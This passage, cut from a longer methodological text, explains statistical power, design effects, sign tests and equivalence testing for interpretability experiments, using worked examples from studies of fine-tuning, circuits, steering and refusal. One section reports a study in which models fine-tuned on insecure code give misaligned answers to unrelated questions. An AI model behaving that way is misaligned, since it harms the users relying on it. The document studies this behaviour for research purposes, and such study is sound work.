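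σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / (nm).

With independent measurements it would be σ²/(nm). The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of measurements by it gives the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For five models with 200 prompts each and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the 1,000 measurements are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. As the number of prompts per model, m, grows, n_eff approaches n/r but cannot exceed it, and here that limit is 16.7.

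The limit exists because r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between models. Adding prompts averages out the variation within model 1 but not the difference between model 1 and a typical model, because every measurement of model 1 includes that difference.

| Correlation r | 5 models, 10 prompts each | 5 models, 200 prompts each | 5 models, unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
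| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 46 | 334 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At r = 0.3, ten prompts per model provide most of the available precision. Ten models with ten prompts each have an effective sample size of 27, so those 100 measurements give a more precise estimate than 1,000 measurements from five models. A team that treated the 1,000 measurements as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of almost eight, and its test at the 5% level would then produce false positives about 80% of the time.

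The formula describes the precision of a mean and assumes that every unit has the same number of measurements, all measurements have the same variance, r is the same for every pair within a unit, and measurements from different units are uncorrelated. The third assumption fails for tokens because adjacent tokens resemble each other more than distant ones do. The last often fails too, because teams usually run the same 200 prompts on every model. If some prompts happen to suit direction A, they raise the score in all five models. For a claim that also covers new prompts, the effective sample size is then lower than the formula gives.

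r must be estimated from the quantity being tested. Five models might differ widely in how flattering their answers are but respond to direction A by nearly the same amount. Then r is high for the raw scores but low for the differences direction A makes, and extra prompts help more than you would expect from the raw scores. But a team with five models can estimate r only roughly, because it has just five values to judge how much models differ.

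For the same reason, the test still has n = 5 even though the effective sample size is 16. The team has only five independent averages, so the smallest attainable two-sided p-value remains 0.0625. The additional prompts make each average more precise, which can make all five more likely to have the same sign.

### Correlation misleads the sign test too

The sign test assumes that observations are independent, though it does not assume that they are normally distributed. Cai (2021), in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test*, proves that if every pair of normally distributed observations has the same positive correlation, a two-sided sign test rejects a true null hypothesis too often at any significance level below 0.25. The false positive rate approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1.

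Six differences all have the same sign by chance 3.1% of the time if they are independent, but 29% of the time (2/7) if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

Cai also proves that the test rejects too often when only two of the observations are correlated, though by much less. If two of six differences have a correlation of 0.5, all six agree by chance 4.2% of the time. If the two are identical, this rises to 6.25%, the smallest attainable p-value for five pairs, because the duplicate adds no information. A team that counts two fine-tuned versions of one model among its six models risks this kind of error. Cai's version of the test decides borderline cases at random so that its false-positive rate is exactly alpha for independent data. The ordinary test with six independent pairs has a false-positive rate somewhat below 5%, so it can stay under 5% with a mild correlation but not with a strong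 one.

The general result follows from treating each observation as the sum of a component that all the observations share and a component of its own. Given the value of the shared component, the observations are independent, but they centre on that value, which is almost never zero. Cai shows separately that the sign test rejects more often than alpha when independent observations centre on something other than zero. The rejection rate averaged over all possible values of the shared component must therefore exceed alpha.

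If the observations are prompts run on one model, the shared component is that model's deviation from the average model. A significant result is correct about that model and becomes a false positive only when the researcher presents it as a finding about the training recipe.

### When more data is available

Interpretability researchers sometimes hear that they should not settle for a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, because they can easily collect more data. This is good advice, because in a study with 80% power, only about a quarter of the significant p-values fall in that range. If most of a paper's significant p-values are around 0.03, its experiments probably had low power or its results were selected.

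The advice works well for prompts, because a team that gets p = 0.03 from 100 prompts can run 1,000 more the same afternoon, provided the new ones are not paraphrases of the old. Extending the experiment only when the first result is significant, and requiring the larger sample to be significant too, can't increase false positives, because a result must pass two tests instead of one. Extending it only after a p-value of 0.06 does increase them.

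Models are harder to add, and developers of large models often release only one. A researcher who needs concepts with an established structure, such as the months of the year, may also find only a few. A p-value of 0.03 should be interpreted differently with so few observations, because it is roughly the smallest two-sided p-value attainable with six pairs or with two groups of four models.

If a team has few models and adds prompts instead, its p-value for a claim about those models will fall. But once each model's average is precise, more prompts will hardly change the evidence about other models.

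### Four training runs and six distances

Chen and colleagues address this problem in a study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Researchers usually compare a base model with one fine-tuned version and attribute the difference to the fine-tuning. But a second run of the same recipe would differ from the first, and researchers cannot tell by how much from a single comparison.

Chen and colleagues used *supervised fine-tuning* to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to imitate examples of correct calls to software functions. They trained four runs with different seeds for 29 steps each. To compare the resulting models, they passed 500 texts through each one and read the features at layers 14 and 22 with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. For each model, they recorded which layer 14 features were active together with which layer 22 features, and kept the 10,000 strongest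 pairs. The distance between two models is the share of pairs in either model's list that appear in only one of the two lists.

Each run ended between 0.057 and 0.062 from the base model, and any two runs were between 0.034 and 0.038 apart. The runs were therefore clearly closer to each other than to the base model, but the distance between them was still more than half their distance from the base.

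Four runs give six pairwise distances. Another fine-tuned model, trained earlier, had a distance from the base that exceeded the average distance between two runs by 17.8 standard deviations. (The paper reports z = −17.8, which is negative because it measures similarity.) Under a normal distribution, the p-value would be around 10⁻⁷⁰. Chen and colleagues do not calculate one and use z only to describe the size of the difference, because the six distances are not independent. Each run contributes to three of them, so one unusual run would change half the distances.

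The paper instead tests the null hypothesis that the base model is interchangeable with the runs. Its Proposition 1 shows that p cannot be lower than 1/(k + 1), even if all k runs are further from the base than any two runs are from each other. A result ranked against k random controls has the same minimum p-value. With four runs, the minimum is 1/5, however large the effect.

A model is the odd one out if its distance to every other model exceeds every distance among the others. Two models, A and C, cannot both be the odd one out, because for any third model, G, the distance from A to G would have to be both larger and smaller than the distance from C to G. At most one of the k + 1 models can therefore be the odd one out. If the models are interchangeable, each is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base model is at most 1/(k + 1).

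If a researcher compares only one run with the base, the p-value can be no smaller than 1/k, which is 1/4 here. Chen and colleagues reject ranking that comparison among the six distances between runs, because doing so treats the distances as six observations and makes the bound appear to be 1/7.

Chen and colleagues later trained 20 runs, one more than the minimum for reaching 0.05. All 20 were further from the base than any two were from each other, which gives p = 1/21, or 0.048. The original four runs had already shown this pattern with a very similar effect size, so the extra 16 mainly lowered the smallest attainable p-value.

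A comparison between two recipes needs fewer runs. Chen and colleagues also trained four runs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. After the same 29 steps, the DPO runs were between 0.032 and 0.036 from the base, and this range did not overlap with that of the supervised runs. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.029, the smallest possible for two groups of four. They calculated it after seeing the data. The recipes also had different learning rates, so the result does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

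The 1/5 assumes that the base model is interchangeable with the runs, which is debatable because every run starts from it. Runs that moved away from the base in unrelated directions would tend to end up farther from each other than from the base. Here they ended up closer to each other, which suggests that they moved partly in a common direction and that the evidence is stronger than 1/5 implies. Chen and colleagues do not claim this for their distance measure. They rely on the size of the effect and on a replication in Llama-3.1-8B, where all four runs were again farther from the base than any two runs were from each other. The nearest run's distance from the base was 1.7 times the largest distance between runs.

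Comparing DPO with its own reruns gave a much less clear result. The number of runs outside the range was three out of four after 12 steps, one after 29 and three after 60, while the distance from the base hardly changed. An earlier version of the paper had reported counts of zero, two and four, which the team interpreted as an effect that grew with training. The team then discovered that it had processed some models on different types of GPU, and that switching types could shift the same model's list of feature pairs about as much as retraining did. After processing everything on one type, it withdrew the claim. A count out of four changes easily when the values lie close to the threshold.

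The case also shows that "a different seed" can mean several things. The supervised runs differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training data, but the original DPO runs all used the same data order, so the distances between them left out one source of variation. When Chen and colleagues trained four more DPO runs with shuffled data for 29 steps, the distances between runs varied more and none of the four lay outside the range. Variation between seeds reflects the full variation in a training recipe only if the seeds change everything that a new run would change.

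For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards correct answers. None of the five available runs lay outside the range, although training raised accuracy on the task from 53% to about 89%. The range reflected more than seed variation, because the runs also differed in length and one used a different reward. They call the result a non-detection and do not claim that reinforcement learning left the features unchanged. All the runs could have shared a change too small to stand out from the differences between them.

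### Circuits from resampled prompts

For a claim about one model, prompts are the natural unit, and researchers can usually get as many as they need. In the circuit searches by Méloux and colleagues, the circuits overlapped by 56% on average across *bootstrap* samples, which are made by drawing from the existing prompts at random and putting each one back before the next draw. A typical bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of them. The overlap was 79% with new sets of prompts from the same kind of source and 80% with paraphrased prompts. Some of the instability under the bootstrap may therefore come from having fewer distinct prompts, and a larger dataset would reduce that part.

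Adding prompts does not remove a circuit's dependence on the settings used to find it. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of settings, such as how to approximate each connection's effect and whether to combine effects across prompts by sum or median. They compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On a task that requires the model to produce a later year than the one in the prompt, one circuit had an 8.6% overlap with the typical one. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, which implies that they shared three. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so there was little reason to prefer either on accuracy.

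On another task, identifying who receives an object in a story, the lowest overlap was 7.1%, or a single shared connection. This is less striking because every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, and two circuits that describe a mechanism poorly need not resemble each other.

The choice of settings and the way the researcher corrupts the prompts both change the quantity that the search estimates. These choices are not random draws, so averaging over more prompts cannot remove their effect. When Méloux and colleagues varied the amount of noise added to GPT-2 small's inputs, the circuits changed too. Researchers who make a claim about a circuit must therefore name the procedure as well as the model and the task, or show that other reasonable procedures find the same circuit.

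One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 80%. The samples all reuse the same prompts and the same model, so they are not 100 independent experiments. The threshold is also stricter for small circuits. If two circuits have six connections each and share five, their overlap is 5/7, or 71%.

The paper also reports that circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and suggests that larger models may be harder to analyse. The unit of observation for that claim is the model, and there are three models, one of which is a fine-tuned version of another. The hundreds of circuits establish that these models differ under these methods, but provide very little evidence about whether size is the reason.

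### Exact scores on a fixed set

Some researchers reject the premise that a result needs a sample size. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) evaluates steering methods intended to make a model refuse harmful requests that it previously answered. It uses 50 such failures per model. For each failure, it generates variants of the harmful request, which the model should refuse, and harmless prompts with similar wording or structure, which the model should answer. It reports no error bars, on the grounds that the models always choose the most probable next token and the prompts are fixed. The scores are exact for this set of prompts, like accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

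This describes the results correctly, and a p-value could add nothing to the description. The way the failures were chosen is also an argument against error bars, though the paper does not make it. Canesse and colleagues selected the 50 most serious failures they could find for each model rather than a random sample, so an error bar based on resampling them would describe a population that is hard to define.

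Most readers want to know whether one method is better than another, and the argument does not extend to that claim. With a method called AdaSteer, Mistral 7B refused 77.2% of the harmful prompts, and with another, AlphaSteer, it refused 73.2%. Canesse and colleagues then replaced the generated prompts with new ones written by a different language model. AdaSteer's score fell to 75.8% and AlphaSteer's rose to 82.6%, which reversed their order. Several other scores moved by about ten points. An error bar should convey this kind of variation, even though both sets of scores are exact.

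Averaged over the four models, the methods ranked in the same order with the new prompts, which supports the paper's conclusion that its overall rankings do not depend on who wrote the prompts. But both averages cover the same four models. On those models, AlphaSteer preserved the most answers to harmless prompts, 89.7% on average, and the simplest method, which steers every prompt in the same way, preserved the fewest, 51.5%. Although the ranking was consistent across thousands of prompts, it nearly reversed on a fifth, much larger model, Llama-4-Scout, where AlphaSteer preserved the fewest, 74.8%, and the simplest method preserved 94.5%.

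## How large must an effect be for a small experiment to find it?

With six models, a two-sided sign test can reach 0.05 only if the effect has the same sign in all six, and a direction that works in most models will often fail in at least one. A team that has checked the smallest attainable p-value therefore also needs to know the test's power.

### A significant result can be possible but unlikely

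Suppose direction A would raise the score in 80% of the models that the training recipe could produce. The probability that it raises the score in all six models is 0.8⁶, or 0.26, so the team would miss the effect in about three experiments out of four. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. To reach that with six models, direction A would have to raise the score in about 96% of the models that the recipe could produce, because 0.96⁶ is about 0.8.

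With 20 models, the test rejects the null hypothesis if at least 15 differences are positive. If the true rate of positive differences is 80%, this happens about 80% of the time. The larger sample helps mainly because the result can still be significant when a quarter of the differences are negative.

| Pairs | Positive differences needed | Power if the true rate is 70% | Power if the true rate is 80% | Rate needed for 80% power |
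|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 0 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column gives the *minimum detectable effect* (MDE), the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Here the effect is a success rate. If the differences are normally distributed, a rate of 0.96 means their average is about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. With six models, the signed-rank and sign-flip tests have the same MDE, because they too can reach 0.05 only if all the differences have the same sign. A t-test can detect an average of 1.43 standard deviations if its normality assumption holds.

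### The formula for an average difference

A simple approximation works for averages. Suppose an experiment yields n paired differences with standard deviation SD. If the experiment were repeated many times, the mean difference would vary with a standard deviation of SD/√n, called the *standard error* (SE).

In a large sample, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis when the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed mean will fall above that threshold half the time, so the power is 50%. To raise the power to 80%, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Adding the two gives

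MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SD / √n.

Because the MDE is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many units. Rearranging the formula gives the sample size needed to detect an effect of size δ, n = (2.8 × SD / δ)². Direction B had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 50 models.

The calculation is easy, but researchers still get it wrong or leave it out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents rather than interpretability, plans a comparison with a standard error of 3.0 to 3.5 points. An earlier draft gave the minimum detectable effect (MDE) as 4 to 5 points. The formula gives 8 to 10 points, which the paper now reports. It also now states that the design can establish the direction of its main effects but not whether they are smaller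 than 5 points.

The formula is too optimistic for small samples. It uses the threshold 1.96, which is right only if the standard deviation is known. A team with five models must estimate the standard deviation from five values, so the t-test raises the threshold to 2.78. The estimate also varies from one experiment to the next, which makes high power harder to achieve. The exact calculation accounts for both the higher threshold and this variation. The table gives every effect in standard deviations of the paired differences.

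| Pairs | MDE from the formula | Exact MDE for a t-test | Smallest observed effect that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.62 | 3.26 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 2.13 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

With five models, the formula gives an MDE of 1.25 standard deviations, but the correct value is about 1.7. For direction A, whose standard deviation was 0.24, the correct MDE is about 0.4 points. The formula understates the MDE by half with three pairs and by about a tenth with ten.

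A better approximation replaces the two normal values with the corresponding t-distribution values. *ZAPS-DA* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study of control policies, does this for 150 paired episodes, where the multiplier rises only from 2.80 to 2.82. With five pairs it rises to 3.72, which gives an MDE of 1.66 standard deviations, close to the exact 1.68. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of model training, uses a fixed multiplier of 2.9 for differences between runs with the same seed. This multiplier is adequate for a few dozen seeds but too low for five.

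These calculations all need a standard deviation, and a small pilot experiment estimates it poorly. For the five direction A values, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.14 to 0.69, so the MDE for five models could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 points. It is safer to plan with a standard deviation from the upper part of its interval, or to use one from a larger experiment on a similar measure.

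### Effects below the MDE can still be significant

An observed effect can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the MDE. In a large sample, a result is significant when the observed effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is only 70% of the MDE. In *ZAPS-DA*, for example, the MDE was 24.2 units of reward, and the observed difference was 17.8 units, with p = 0.040. The test has 50% power for a true effect of 17.0 units.

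*ZAPS-DA* also reports an "achieved power" of 0.54, calculated by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. This number adds no information beyond the p-value, because a result with p = 0.05 always has an achieved power of about 50%, and a higher p-value always gives a lower figure. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* avoids the problem by calculating the MDE from the observed standard deviation alone. It calls the result the *realised MDE* and warns against treating it as achieved power or as a strict limit on detection.

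### Yes-or-no outcomes

Researchers often record a behaviour as present or absent, such as whether a model refuses a request. Suppose a team runs the same prompts with and without steering. A prompt counts as +1 if the model refuses only with steering, −1 if it refuses only without it, and 0 if steering makes no difference. Prompts on which the two runs disagree are *discordant pairs*. If a share ψ of the prompts is discordant and the net effect is small, these values have a standard deviation of about √ψ, and the formula becomes

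MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(ψ / n).

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) depends on how many answers steering changes as well as on the number of prompts. With 200 prompts, it is about 14 points if steering changes half the answers and about 4.4 points if it changes 5% of them. The second figure is close to the largest possible effect, since changing 5% of the answers can move the refusal rate by at most 5 points. The usual exact test for such data, McNemar's test, is a sign test on the discordant pairs, which are the prompts whose answers changed. It treats the other prompts as ties and cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs.

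Lin (2026) applied this calculation outside interpretability, in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, an evaluation of methods for choosing which video frames a model sees before it answers a question. One method and a simple baseline disagreed on 37 of 200 questions, so the MDE was 8.5 points. According to Lin, papers in this area typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. With the same share of disagreements, detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 580 questions, and detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 3,600.

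### Why significant results from weak designs are too large

A team running a low-power experiment will probably miss a real effect. If the team does find the effect, its estimate will probably be too large, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance.

With five models, a two-sided t-test is significant only if the observed mean is at least 1.24 observed standard deviations from zero. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, the test has a power of about 14%, and any significant result overstates the size of Cohen's d by a factor of at least 2.5. This is partly because a result is more likely to be significant when the five values happen to lie close together, which makes the standard deviation too small. The mean is also inflated, averaging about twice the true value among significant results. About one significant result in 70 has the wrong sign.

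A follow-up experiment that relies on such an estimate will be too small. A team that assumed d = 1.24 was accurate would calculate that it needed eight new models. If the true value is 0.5, eight models give a power of 23%, and the team needs 34. If the replication fails, the team may wrongly conclude that the first result was a false positive.

The exaggeration shrinks quickly as power rises. The next table shows this for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level in a large sample, along with the spread of the significant p-values.

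| Power | Average significant estimate, relative to the true effect | p from 0.01 to 0.05 | p from 0.001 to 0.01 | p below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.12 times | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| 50% | 1.41 times | 46% | 35% | 18% |
| 20% | 2.25 times | 64% | 29% | 7% |

At 80% power, p-values below 0.001 are more common than those between 0.01 and 0.05, but at 20% power they are only about one-ninth as common. A cluster of p-values just below 0.05, which the previous section described as a sign of low power, is therefore also a sign of inflated estimates. A single p-value of 0.03 is little evidence of either, because it is fairly common at any power. The pattern does not appear in tests such as the eight-pair sign test, whose only significant p-value is 0.0078.

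Lin measured the same four comparisons on 200 questions and on all 900, and the results show how unreliable small-sample estimates can be. Three of the estimates from the 200 questions were between 1.6 and 3.8 times the size of those from the full set. The fourth was a loss of 3.0 points on the 200 questions and a gain of 0.6 on all 900. Lin had developed some of the methods on those 200 questions, which may have favoured them, so Lin also drew 20,000 random sets of 200 for one comparison. The effect on all 900 questions was a gain of 1.2 points, but 35.8% of the random sets showed a loss. Only 2.8% of the sets gave a significant result. Significance required a difference of about 6 points, so a significant gain would have been about five times the effect on the full set.

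This exaggeration comes from selection. If a team reports all its estimates, significant or not, they are right on average even when power is low. They become biased when researchers publish, highlight or build on only the significant ones.

### What some real designs could detect

Pairing can make a small effect detectable with a moderate sample. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions. One experiment compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. For each dataset, Nadaf calculated the first training step and how far it would push the model towards misaligned answers on 195 unrelated prompts. Nadaf then grouped paraphrased prompts into 75 clusters and used the clusters as the units.

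The insecure code pushed harder in 69% of clusters. In the study's units, the average difference was 1.30 million, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.88 million. The numbers are large because the step changes every trainable parameter by one unit. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.30 million and an MDE of about 0.83 million, well below the observed difference.

The effect was tiny by another measure, *Cliff's delta*, which is the probability that a random value from one condition exceeds a random value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. Here it was 0.075, so a random value for insecure code exceeds one for teaching material only about 54% of the time. The experiment could still detect the difference because clusters that respond strongly to one dataset also respond strongly to the other, with a correlation of 0.99. Subtracting one value from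 the other within each cluster removes almost all of that shared variation. If the two conditions vary equally, an unpaired comparison of the same size would have had an MDE ten times as large and would almost certainly have missed the effect.

A detectable effect may not be important. Training on ordinary chat data would have pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did, according to a version of the measure that adjusts for scale. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of the expected order. But this comparison used only eight questions, so it is weak evidence about behaviour in either direction.

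Nadaf reports a realised MDE of 0.335 standard deviations for another experiment, which removed the persona subspace and compared the effect on two kinds of prompt. This MDE is calculated with all 195 prompts in the first group as units. Nadaf acknowledges that it would be materially larger with the 75 clusters as units, and by the square-root rule it could be as high as 0.54.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) shows how a team can choose its sample size before collecting data. Participants saw examples of images that did and did not activate a unit of an image classifier, then predicted which of two images would strongly activate it. Each unit's score was the share of correct answers. In a pilot study with lab members, two classifiers differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between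 units, so Cohen's d was 0.67. The researchers also judged that a difference of at least 10 points would matter in practice. This second reason is important because a pilot estimate alone may be exaggerated.

The study needed at least 86 units per model for a rank-sum test to have 95% power at a significance level of 0.01, which left room to correct for five tests. It used 84 because, with 30 answers per unit and 40 answers per participant, that number needs exactly 63 participants. If the standard deviation in the main study was similar, the design could detect a difference of about 6.5 points with 80% power at the 0.05 level. Even with a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs of the nine models, it would have had about 85% power to detect a 10-point difference. These calculations make it easier to interpret the finding that most differences were not significant. However, the power applies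 to comparisons between particular models, while the sample for the title's claim about scale is nine models.

The training experiment in *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) is at the other extreme. It is a reinforcement learning experiment, not an interpretability one, but it has the small number of seeds typical of both. Zhang compared methods of deciding which steps deserve credit when a language model succeeds or fails at a household task in a text-based game. Each method had three training runs, each tested on 128 tasks. For six planned comparisons between methods, the standard deviation of the three paired differences ranged from 3.4 to 15.8 points.

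The MDEs for one-sided tests ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 points. Two-sided tests would have needed effects about 40% larger. At the strictest threshold of the Holm correction for six tests, the MDEs rose to between 19.3 and 89.7 points. The 89.7-point MDE was for a test of whether one method performed worse than another whose average success rate was 37%. A rate of 37% cannot fall by 89.7 points, so the test could not have had 80% power at that threshold for any possible effect.

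One bad run caused much of this. The worse method had success rates of 40.6% and 39.1% in two runs, but 9.4% in the third, where the format of the model's answers had collapsed. It was 7.3 points behind the other method across all three pairs of runs, but 1.6 points ahead when the third pair was excluded.

Zhang also gives an MDE of about 11.8 points for comparing two individual runs on the 128 tasks, based on about 28 discordant pairs. Pooling the three seeds as though they provided 384 independent tasks would reduce this to 7.0 points. Zhang calls that figure optimistic because it ignores the observed variation between seeds.

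The last case comes from experiments on how refusal works in language models. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes patching activations between matched prompts that differed in harmful content. With 23 pairs of prompts, replacing the full activations changed a refusal score in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 0.0833. Replacing only the part along three directions associated with moral content changed it by 0.0282. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) was 0.0238.

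| Study | Units | Measure | MDE at 80% power, unless stated | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | 23 prompt pairs | change in refusal score | 0.0238 | 0.0833 and 0.0282 |
| Nadaf, first training step | 75 prompt clusters | push towards misaligned answers | about 0.83 million (calculated from the interval) | 1.30 million |
| Nadaf, removal of the subspace | 195 and 120 prompts | difference between two kinds of prompt | 0.335 SD | not significant |
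| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 (historical) | 84 units per model | share of correct predictions | planned for 10 points with 95% power | mostly not significant |
| Zhang (reinforcement learning) | 3 seed pairs | success rate | 7.8 to 36.4 points, one-sided | 0.5 to 7.3 points, none significant |
| Lin (video evaluation) | 200 questions | accuracy | 8.5 points | 3.5 points, not significant |

These studies cannot show how much power a typical interpretability experiment has. They appear here because they report enough detail to calculate an MDE, and researchers who report that much may well plan their experiments more carefully than most.

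### Comparing two effects by their MDEs

Reblitz-Richardson's first analysis of the refusal experiment used 11 pairs of prompts. One patch had an effect above its minimum detectable effect (MDE) and a comparison patch did not, so Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal depends on features outside the moral directions. The later paper rejects this reasoning because a difference in statistical power does not show that the patches have different kinds of effect.

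Comparing an effect with the MDE doesn't show whether the effect exists, because the MDE depends on the number of pairs. In the second analysis, the MDE was 0.0238 with 23 pairs. If the variation between pairs stayed the same, it would be about 0.034 with 11 pairs and 0.018 with 42. An effect of 0.0282 would exceed the MDE with 23 or 42 pairs but not with 11. A researcher who classified effects by whether they exceeded the MDE would therefore conclude that the moral directions affected refusal in the two larger experiments but not in the smallest, even though the model was the same.

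People often make the same mistake with p-values, concluding that direction A has a larger effect than direction B because A's effect is significant and B's is not. The team has to test the difference between the two effects. Reblitz-Richardson did this for one claim and found that patching the three moral directions changed refusal by 0.031 more than patching three random directions, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.043.

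Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each effect by the full patch's effect on the same measure, so that effects on different measures can be compared. With 23 pairs, the moral directions reproduced about 34% of the full patch's effect on refusal and about 52% of its effect on the model's moral judgement. The corrected conclusion was that these directions carry part of the information that refusal depends on.

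That conclusion did not hold either when Reblitz-Richardson increased the number of moral directions from 3 to 16. The share for judgement rose from 46% to 66%, but the share for refusal stayed below about a third, close to what a single direction for harmfulness achieved. The current interpretation is that refusal mainly uses information about harm. A replication brought the total to 42 pairs and showed the same plateau. A secondary comparison of the ratios was still inconclusive, at 0.21 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Ratios are noisier than the effects they compare, so a sample large enough to detect each effect may be too small to compare them.

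### Calculating power from saved data

Reblitz-Richardson had calculated beforehand that 42 pairs would probably not settle the comparison, and the result was inconclusive. The paper's rule is to save the result for every pair of prompts, use the variation between these results to calculate the MDE at several sample sizes, and only then decide whether to run a larger experiment. The calculation needs no new runs of the model.

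The same patching method gave erratic results for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The interval for the comparison of ratios, calculated from the saved data, ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and no feasible number of prompts would have narrowed it enough. The refusal score was also already near its maximum on the harmful prompts, a problem discussed in the next section. Reblitz-Richardson therefore changed the measurement instead of repeating the experiment with more prompts.

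When a team uses saved data in this way, it should take the standard deviation from the earlier experiment but not the effect size. The earlier effect may be exaggerated, especially if the team continued because it was significant. The team should plan for the smallest effect that would matter, such as the 10-point difference that Zimmermann and colleagues chose.

For tests without a simple formula, the team can simulate the experiment. It draws artificial data with a known effect, applies the planned test, repeats this a few thousand times and counts how often the test rejects the null hypothesis. Setting the effect to zero in the same program checks the false-positive rate. Nadaf ran such simulations before taking measurements, and three of them changed a design. One compared two ways to summarise a judge model's scores for the answers, the percentage below a fixed cut-off and the average.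 The judge used only about ten distinct scores, so the percentage depended heavily on how often it gave one particular number. In the simulation the percentage was fragile, whereas the average was unbiased and had accurate confidence intervals, so Nadaf used the average as the main summary and the percentage as a secondary one.

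## Does a null result show that there is no effect?

Direction B changed the behaviour score by 0.10 points on average, with p = 0.43. An experiment with five models would often miss even a fairly large effect, so the p-value alone isn't enough to decide whether to abandon the direction. The team also needs an interval for the effect and a judgement about how large it would have to be to matter.

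### Four possible conclusions

That judgement is the *smallest effect of interest*, and it has to come from what the team wants to do with the result. If readers cannot tell apart answers whose flattery ratings differ by less than half a point, the team might choose 0.5. If the team plans to combine several directions whose effects add up, it might choose 0.2. Either choice defines a *margin* around zero, which for 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

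The team can then check whether its 95% interval excludes zero and whether its 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. Together, the two checks lead to one of four conclusions.

| Conclusion | 95% interval | 90% interval | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect found | excludes zero | reaches beyond the margin | direction A, 0.73 to 1.19, margin 0.5 |
| Effect bounded below what matters | includes zero | inside the margin | direction B, −0.14 to 0.34, margin 0.5 |
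| Undecided | includes zero | reaches beyond the margin | direction B, −0.14 to 0.34, margin 0.2 |
| Real but too small to matter | excludes zero | inside the margin | 50 models with direction B's mean and spread, 0.04 to 0.16, margin 0.2 |

The last column gives 90% intervals. Finding an effect doesn't establish that it matters unless the whole interval lies beyond the margin, as it does for direction A.

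The second and third conclusions both come with a non-significant p-value. A null result is *informative* if it rules out effects large enough to matter, and *uninformative* if the data are compatible both with no effect and with one that matters. Direction B's five numbers give an informative null for a margin of 0.5 but an uninformative one for a margin of 0.2.

### Two one-sided tests

In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, rather than that it is zero, as in an ordinary test. Rejecting this hypothesis is therefore evidence that the effect is small. The usual method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in a 1987 paper on whether two formulations of a drug are equally well absorbed. The psychologist Daniël Lakens published a practical guide to it in 2017.

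For a margin of 0.5, the team tests two null hypotheses, that the effect is at least 0.5 and that it is at most −0.5. Direction B has a standard error of 0.114, so the two test statistics are

(0.10 − 0.5) / 0.114 = −3.5 and (0.10 + 0.5) / 0.114 = 5.3.

With five models, the one-sided p-values are 0.012 and 0.003. Both are below 0.05, so the team can conclude that the effect lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It reports the larger p-value, 0.012, because the conclusion depends on both tests rejecting. For a margin of 0.2, the p-values are 0.21 and 0.029, so the team can rule out a fall of 0.2 points but not a rise of that size.

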